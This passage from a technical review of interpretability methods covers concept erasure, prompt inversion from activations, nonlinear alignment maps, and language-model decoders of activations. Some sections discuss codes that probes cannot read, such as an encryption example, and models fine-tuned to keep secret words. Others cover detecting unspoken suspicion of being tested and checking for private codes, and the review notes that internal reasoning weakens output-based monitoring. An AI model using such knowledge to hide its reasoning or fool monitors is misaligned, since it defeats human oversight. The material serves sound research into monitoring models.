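where μ is the overall mean, δ the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Up to scale, v·(h − μ) is the score of a linear probe fitted by least squares. LEACE moves each activation along δ until this probe gives it the average score.

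Belrose and colleagues applied it to BERT's vectors for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### The spread that remains

Suppose b, the property to erase, is either +1 or −1, and a, an unrelated feature, is either +2 or −2. A layer holds two numbers, ReLU(a + b) and b, and all four combinations of a and b are equally common. The class means are (1.5, 1) for b = +1 and (0.5, −1) for b = −1, so their difference δ is (1, 2). The formula gives v = (0, 0.5), so LEACE subtracts b/2 times (1, 2) from each activation.

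| b | a | Before erasure | After erasure | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 0) | 2.25 |
| +1 | −2 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | 2.25 |
| −1 | +2 | (1, −1) | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| −1 | −2 | (0, −1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 |

Both classes now have the mean (1, 0), but one is spread three times as widely as the other. Squaring the first number's distance from 1 recovers b without error. In BlueDot's network, the country classes also had nearly equal means, although nobody had erased country.

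The ReLU is responsible for what remains. Changing b changes the unit's output when a is +2 but not when a is −2. LEACE subtracts the average effect, which is too little in the first case and too much in the second. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe this in general. The part of ReLU(a + b) that changes sign with b is

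½b + ½ab / max(|a|, |b|).

A linear edit can remove the first term. The second term is a compressed form of the product ab. If a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, this term is uncorrelated with b, so linear erasure leaves it in place.

Linear probes can still recover some information about a concept after LEACE. In the table, the rule "b is +1 if the first number exceeds 2" is right three times out of four, which is possible because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures ranking. If "no" examples always give 0, and "yes" examples give 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 the rest, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 0.67.

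The guarantee also applies only to the full set of inputs, not to subsets of it. Among inputs with a = +2, a threshold of 2 on the first number recovers b perfectly, and among those with a = −2, a reversed threshold does. On the biographies, erasure reduced the average gap between how often a classifier recognized women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158. The lack of a guarantee for subsets may explain this result.

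### From spread back to mean

The next layer can restore b in the example with two units, since ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) is 1.5 when b is +1 and 0.5 when b is −1. Even one of these units makes the class means differ. ReLU(x − 1) averages 0.75 when b is +1 and 0.25 when b is −1.

Fischer, René and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, calculated how a ReLU converts a difference in spread into a difference in mean for normally distributed activations. If a unit's input has mean zero and standard deviation σ, its mean output after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so the more widely spread class gets the higher mean. In one of their examples, both classes have mean zero, and each of two activations has a variance of 0.3. The covariance between the activations is +0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. Applying a ReLU to each activation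 separately leaves the class means equal, because each activation has the same variance in both classes. But the projection on (1, 1)/√2 has a variance of 0.55 in one class and 0.05 in the other, so its means after a ReLU are 0.30 and 0.09.

The covariances alone do not determine how much a readout can recover. If the classes are normally distributed, the best readout in this example compares the sizes of the projections on (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and it is right 81% of the time. Fischer and colleagues took the covariances from a version of the XOR problem in which each class consists of two tight clusters, and on those clusters the same readout is right 97.5% of the time.

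### Land and water in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues found this kind of leftover information in DINOv2, a vision model. They trained it to distinguish land birds from water birds on images where the background, land or water, always matched the type of bird. During training, they applied LEACE to the background at layer 9. They then tested probes for the background on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

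At layer 9, the direction that originally separated the backgrounds scored an AUROC of 0.44, and a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59. Nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Both linear readouts worked again within two layers. The small deviations from 0.5 are consistent with the theorem, because AUROC measures ranking and the means need not match exactly on new images.

Plots of the layer-9 activations showed that the land and water images had the same mean but were spread in different directions. A nonlinear probe given only the first two principal components scored 0.842. Fel and colleagues conclude that the background was still encoded in the covariances and that the next layer's nonlinear units turned it back into a difference in means. They add that the experiment does not establish the exact product form of their theory. Probes given all the activations scored much higher, so other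 nonlinear codes could also be present.

The recovery two layers later is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the probes at layer 9, because attention can also restore a feature by copying it from the vectors of other image patches if the erasure did not cover them. Linear erasure does not always leave information that a nonlinear probe can read. When Fel and colleagues applied it at DINOv2's last layer, the linear and nonlinear probes both failed.

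A small artificial network gives clearer evidence that later layers can use what remains. Fel and colleagues trained it with one ReLU block before a linear erasure and one after, repeating the erasure every ten training steps. Linear probes recovered almost nothing about the erased feature, yet the network predicted its target with 80% accuracy, above the 65.2% maximum possible without the feature. When they removed the ReLU block after the erasure, leaving only a linear output, accuracy fell to 50%, even though an MLP probe still explained 93% of the variance in the feature.

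### Erasing squares and products

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the theorem to polynomial probes. A probe of degree N can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average of every product of up to N activations is the same in all classes. For quadratic probes, the condition is that all classes have the same mean and covariance.

The QLEACE method does this by applying a different linear map and shift to each class. In the example with a and b, it would rescale the distances from the mean, which are 1.5 in one class and 0.5 in the other, to 1 in both. That removes b completely, while a can still be read. However, choosing the right map requires knowing b for every input, including new ones.

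An edit that depends on the label can also add information about it. Quirke and Belrose tested QLEACE on images, where pixel values have a fixed range. QLEACE applies a different map to each class, which turns this range into a differently shaped box for each class, and a network can learn to recognize the boxes. They measured how hard the classes were to learn by the area under the curve of test loss against the amount of training data. On normalized images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, QLEACE raised this measure from 7.1 to 11.4 for a simple MLP. For ConvNeXt, a more sophisticated image classifier, QLEACE lowered the measure from 5.1 to 1.7, so the erased images were easier to classify than the originals.

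Treating every input alike avoids this problem but removes more of the other information. A second method by Quirke and Belrose deletes the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. *MANCE* (2026) likewise applies LEACE and then removes the two main eigenvectors of the difference between the two covariance matrices. In the example, only one direction is left after LEACE, so deleting it would erase both a and b. Quirke and Belrose's label-free method also leaves some quadratic information, and in most of their tests it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. They advise caution with all known forms of quadratic erasure.

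### Erasure against any probe

A kernel is a similarity measure that implicitly compares two vectors by a large set of nonlinear features. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender linearly from such a set of features, then trained an MLP to produce ordinary word vectors whose features matched the result. A probe using the same polynomial kernel then identified gender with only 59% accuracy on average. A probe using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%, and an MLP with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel was used for erasure. On BERT representations of biographies, one version of the method lowered accuracy at predicting professions by 2.7 percentage points.

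*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) aims instead to make the activations statistically independent of the label. Its method trains a series of encoders to reduce the covariance between nonlinear functions of the activations and functions of the label. With a rich enough family of functions, all these covariances are zero only if the activations contain no information about the label. In practice, the covariances are estimated from a limited sample, and the result is tested with a limited set of probes. In the paper's main comparisons on BERT, the best earlier method left the strongest probe 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought it close to chance.

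How much other information is lost when a concept is removed depends on the data and the model. Akbari and colleagues could remove race from BERT's vectors for tweets with little loss of information about sentiment, provided the method used sentiment labels to determine what to preserve. Removing gender from vectors for biographies reduced accuracy on professions more, though the loss was smaller with newer language models than with BERT. The method produces a new set of features rather than an edited activation vector. These features suit a separate classifier, but the network's next layer can't use them directly.

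*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that its method removes a property completely if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly and its internal code is independent of the property across the whole population, not just in the training sample. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that protecting against every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

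### Claims that information is gone

LEACE guarantees that the class means match, so a linear probe's failure afterward doesn't show that the layer has lost the information. To claim that it has, one should at least train nonlinear probes on the same activations and linear probes on later layers. The evidence that CLIP's end-of-text vector loses spatial relations is stronger, because an MLP probe failed there as well as a linear one.

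The same problem affects experiments that use erasure to test which features a network uses. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect on BERT's predictions was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, although previous work had found that linear probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. They concluded that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated around layer 11. But BERT has only 12 layers, so the network could rebuild the information over many layers after an early erasure, but has only one layer left after an erasure at layer 11. An unchanged output after a single linear erasure is therefore poor evidence that a network does not use a feature.

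A large change is more informative if removing random directions has no such effect. Belrose and colleagues also repeated the erasure at the input to every block of LLaMA-7B, recalculating it each time for the already edited activations. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Even this procedure may underestimate how much the model relies on part of speech, because the nonlinear units inside a block can recover the information and use it before the next erasure.

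## Decoders strong enough to find anything, and codes that need a key

After linear erasure, an activation vector probably still determines the text that produced it. For a yes/no feature, LEACE moves every activation along a single direction δ, so two texts end up with the same vector only if their original vectors differed by a multiple of δ. An unrestricted decoder could therefore recover the text and infer the gender that LEACE had erased. It could do the same for any other property of the text, even one the network never computed. The conclusions we can draw about a network from a successful readout therefore depend on how much computation the decoder does.

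### Different prompts, different activations

Individual steps of a transformer lose information. Layer normalization, for example, gives practically the same result for a vector and its double. But a language model receives only sequences of tokens, which are far fewer than all possible vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues that language models are invertible for the inputs they actually receive, though not for arbitrary inputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this for decoder-only transformers, the usual design of large language models. With probability one, any two different prompts give different activation vectors at the last token.

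The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it exactly around every point. Like a polynomial, it is zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, unless it is zero everywhere. A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts shows that it is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass on that token's input vector. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first token that differs. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same last-token vector with probability zero. Since there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the probability that any two of them share a vector is also zero.

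The result still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps during training. Each step is also a real-analytic map, and almost everywhere it stretches or bends small regions of weights without flattening them. It therefore can't squeeze a region of positive volume into the zero-volume set of weights where prompts collide.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and exact real numbers. Computers round numbers, so some long prompts must produce the same vector. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, so at 16 bits each, a vector can take 2^65,536 values. Choosing a token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors.

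Such collisions seem to be very rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions.

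### Recovering a prompt by search

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activation vectors. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. To find the first token, it runs the model on one candidate after another until the resulting vector matches the observed one. It then keeps that token and finds the second in the same way. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length.

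On 100 such prompts, SIPIT recovered every token. It took 28 seconds on average, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first, while trying them in random order took more than an hour. It also tolerates errors in the observed vectors, as long as they are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Storing a model's activations at every position therefore in effect stores the user's text.

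SIPIT needs those vectors at every position. The last token's vector alone also determines the prompt, so an inverse exists, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to compute it, and trying all 10^94 possible prompts is infeasible.

They conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is right in their sense of "information", but in that sense we learn almost nothing about a particular network by finding that it contains information. Even an untrained Othello-GPT probably has a different activation vector for every sequence of moves, so the vector determines the board. Yet the MLP probe read the board far more accurately from the trained network. Training produced that difference, and a decoder without limits would not detect it.

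### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal interventions test what a network uses, so they might seem to avoid this problem. Distributed alignment search, for example, rotates the activation vector, replaces some of its coordinates with those from another input, and rotates back. It then checks whether the network's output changes in the same way as a proposed algorithm's output would if one of the algorithm's variables took its value from that other input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible function φ can replace the rotation.

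To illustrate the danger, suppose a network has to decide whether two yes/no inputs, a and b, differ. One of its layers holds two numbers, x and y. The later layers output "yes" if x exceeds 1.5, and they don't use y.

| a | b | Activations (x, y) | Network's answer | φ(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | no | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (2, 0) | yes | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | yes | (1, 0) |
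| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | no | (1, 1) |

At this layer, x already contains the answer, so the network has finished the comparison. But φ makes it look as if the network still held a and b separately and compared them later. For a = 0 and b = 1, the activations are (2, 0), which φ turns into (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate with a 1 from another input gives (1, 1). The inverse of φ turns this into the activations (1, 1), and the network outputs "no", which is correct for a = 1 and b = 1. Every other replacement also works, because the inverse of φ does the comparison.

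A rotation can't produce this result. Suppose we insert *a* from the last row into the first row, and *a* from the third row into the second. In both cases the two activation vectors differ by (0, 1), so after any rotation the replacement changes *x* by the same amount. But the answer should change from "no" to "yes" in one case and from "yes" to "no" in the other.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable φ exists for any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

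- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as token sequences can.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

φ can act as a giant lookup table. Every input has its own vector, so φ can assign that vector any coordinates. Since every output is reachable, the inverse of φ can turn any new combination of coordinates into a vector that leads to the required answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function or that a trained φ will work on new inputs.

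In practice, training finds such a φ surprisingly often. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times or in reverse. For φ they trained a reversible neural network on activations from Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were random, although a random network can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the network solves the task. φ must have learned to produce activations that make the random network output the right name.

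The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer φ matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the first step. A φ with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and a rotation's success followed the model's accuracy more closely.

A second experiment used a small network that had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched within both pairs or within neither. With rotations, the two comparisons were easy to find in early layers and much harder in the third, which suggests that the network had combined them by then. With a nonlinear φ, this difference between layers disappeared. Even on a random network, the most complex φ succeeded more than 80% of the time on this task, which has only two possible answers.

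The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss codes like BlueDot's distance or the onion code of the recurrent networks, but if they allow any map, success is no longer evidence. Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't completely solve the second problem. A rotation sometimes gave the right output more often than the unedited model did, so it may have partly learned the task too.

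### Ways to limit the decoder

Researchers have several safeguards against a similar problem with probes. One is the control task with random labels, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. A probe can learn random labels only by memorizing them, so if it does almost as well on them as on the real labels, its success on the real labels may also be memorization.

A control task does not detect a probe that computes the answer by a general rule. The readout that compared subjects and verbs from different sentences in Pythia would probably pass the control because it would fail on random labels for pairs of words, even though the model had never computed whether the words agreed. Repeating an experiment on a network with random weights would have exposed the perfect matches that Sutter and colleagues found, but it has a similar weakness. If training makes grammatical number easier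 to read, the readout can also compute agreement more easily, even if the trained model never computes it.

Another safeguard is to limit the decoder's size, or to report its accuracy at several sizes. Some researchers measure description length, the number of bits needed to specify both the decoder and the labels it gets wrong. By this measure a lookup table has no advantage, because it takes as many bits to write down as the labels do. But a decoder with a short description can still be too powerful. SIPIT takes only a few lines of code if the model is available, and a few more lines could compute any simple property of the recovered text. A limit on size alone can also exclude the right decoder. On the recurrent networks with an onion code, an MLP probe nearly always failed, while a decoder that removed one token at a time nearly always succeeded.

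To measure usable information, one must first choose a set V of permitted decoders. If V contains every function, and different prompts always have different activations, the usable information about any property of the prompt is the same at every layer. With a smaller V it can rise and fall between layers, as it did for country in BlueDot's network. A reasonable V is the set of functions that the next layer can compute, since the network can do no more than that with the activations in one step, but several layers together can compute more. Even with a well-chosen V, usable information measures only what the network could use, which may differ from what it does use.

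Testing on unseen cases is probably the most effective protection against lookup tables, but the result depends heavily on what counts as unseen. When Sutter and colleagues tested φ on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, its success rate was low. The perfect scores came from new sentences with names that were. Such a test also can't exclude a decoder that does the network's computation itself by a general rule. For example, SIPIT followed by a program that counts words would work on any new prompt.

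It helps more to specify the form of the code in advance and to check that the test can fail. The onion edit, which used only one vector per token and one scale per position, succeeded far more often on small networks trained with feedback than on those trained without it. An eight-layer φ that succeeds even on random networks does not show such a difference.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

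These safeguards are designed for decoders that find too much, but a system can also compute with information that almost no decoder finds. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result, which decrypts to the value the ordinary calculation would have given at that step.

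In 2010 Marten van Dijk and colleagues published a scheme whose simplest form encrypts single bits. The key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, one picks a whole number q and a small whole number r at random and computes

c = pq + 2r + m.

Dividing c by p leaves the remainder 2r + m, which is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0. With the key p = 101, two encryptions of the bit 1 might be 712 and 306.

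| Encrypted number | Remainder after division by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|
| 712 | 5 | 1 |
| 306 | 3 | 1 |
| 712 + 306 = 1,018 | 8 | 0 |
| 712 × 306 = 217,872 | 15 | 1 |

Adding the encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the exclusive-or of the two bits, and multiplying them gives an encryption of their AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Together with the constant 1, these two operations are enough to compute any yes/no function. The remainders grow at each step, and decryption can fail once they would exceed p, so practical schemes use very large keys and extra steps that keep the remainders small.

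Without the key, the numbers look unrelated to the bits. For example, 712, 306 and 409 all encrypt 1, but the first two are even and the third is odd. A linear probe has no pattern to use, and an MLP probe would have to learn the key, 101, which recovers each bit with a single division.

The definition of usable information does not capture this difficulty, because it is based on the best decoder in V. If V contains "the remainder after division by p" for every possible p, the bit is fully usable, even if nobody can find the right p in practice. To claim that a researcher could recover the information, one would also have to show that the researcher could find the decoder with a realistic number of examples and amount of time.

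Editing the bit is much easier than reading it. Adding 1 to an encrypted number changes the remainder from odd to even or from even to odd, which flips the bit without needing the key. An experimenter could therefore change the output in a predictable way while every probe for the bit remained at chance.

The encryption example is conceptual, and Lampinen and colleagues do not report a neural network that learned such a code. They note that homomorphic encryption is usually too slow for practical use, which may hint at why trained networks tend toward simpler codes. An ordinary network would also have to output a readable answer, so its last layers would need to decrypt the result. Its weights would therefore contain the key, and a researcher who can inspect them could in principle find it.

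Their experiments with trained networks show a much smaller gap between what a network computes and what is easy to find in it. They trained a small network to classify its inputs by two properties, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. It learned both perfectly. In the layer before the output, where a linear readout can recover both properties, the simple one accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the activations and the complex one for about 5%. The first principal components separated the inputs clearly by the simple property and hardly at all by the complex one. An analysis that starts with the largest components could therefore miss the complex property, although the network's output depends on it just as much.

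Interventions alone don't solve this problem, because researchers usually edit features they have already found with other methods. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong edit can overwhelm other mechanisms that affect the output, so the edited feature may look like the only one that matters.

### Decoders that write explanations

Some recent decoders are themselves language models. An activation oracle, for example, is trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and usually starts as a copy of that model. A researcher inserts the activation vectors at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt and adds a question in ordinary language. Training requires questions whose answers are known.

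A natural language autoencoder doesn't need such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model writes a short text from an activation vector h, and the other uses only that text to produce an estimate ĥ of the vector. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Both models start as copies of the model under study and first learn from summaries of the text that led to each activation. At that stage the reconstruction explains 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80%.

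A low reconstruction error requires the text to carry information about the activation, but it doesn't require the sentences to be true. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such a false detail can still help the reconstruction by pointing to the right topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighboring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

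The two models might also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is probably in the meaning.

Even a true explanation may contain the decoder's own inferences. One test checked whether explanations contained facts that the prompt implied, such as a user's occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on all their tests of this kind. A decoder that can partly reconstruct the prompt could therefore infer the occupation even if the model under study had not.

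Editing the explanations gives better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and tended to complete the rhyme with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the given line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions to activation vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activation. With a strong enough edit, Claude's next line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

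That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, Claude had to name an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applying the resulting edit at a single token made odd answers much more common. The edit did not insert the word "odd", so it probably changed something that Claude uses to choose between odd and even numbers.

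Explanations about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to detect when Claude suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The explanations mentioned tests more often in safety evaluations than in ordinary use, as one would expect. But in a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations there may have described the topic instead of a suspicion.

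### What an oracle learns to leave out

A decoder can also learn not to report something that its own activations still contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Some copies gave hints about the word without saying it, and others refused to discuss it. They then trained oracles on activations from the original model and from each secret-keeping copy, and asked each oracle for the secret word.

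An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf", although one would expect it to be especially good at this. The table gives the results for models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on data about the secret word.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
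| a model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The failure was specific to the word an oracle was trained on. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracles trained on each word gave that word a low probability and the other a much higher one. Bersia and Gaintseva did not determine why training has this effect. A plausible reason is that traces of the secret word were present throughout the training activations but rarely helped to answer the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore them.

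Linear probes could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations in a late layer, well above chance. But each word came with its own set of fine-tuned models, so the probes may have recognized the model instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem for their probes on the secret-keeping models, and it may also affect the probes on the oracles. More convincingly, they found that removing the changes training made to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle raised the probability of the missing word, so these layers contribute to the failure. The experiment covers one base model, five words and secrets created for the purpose, so it is unclear how often oracles develop blind spots for information that a model hides on its own.

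A more limited decoder is less able to invent content or learn to omit it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* as preliminary work. The lens applies a single linear map at each layer and returns a list of words. They calculate the map from how small changes in the activations affect the model's later computation. In their tests, the lens revealed intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Using only a linear map prevents the lens from writing a false story about a Korean chronicle, but also from reading a distance, a product or an encrypted bit.

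Either kind of decoder could help researchers monitor a model whose written reasoning is incomplete. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As more reasoning stays internal, reading a model's output may catch fewer problems, so Anthropic's interpretability team considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.
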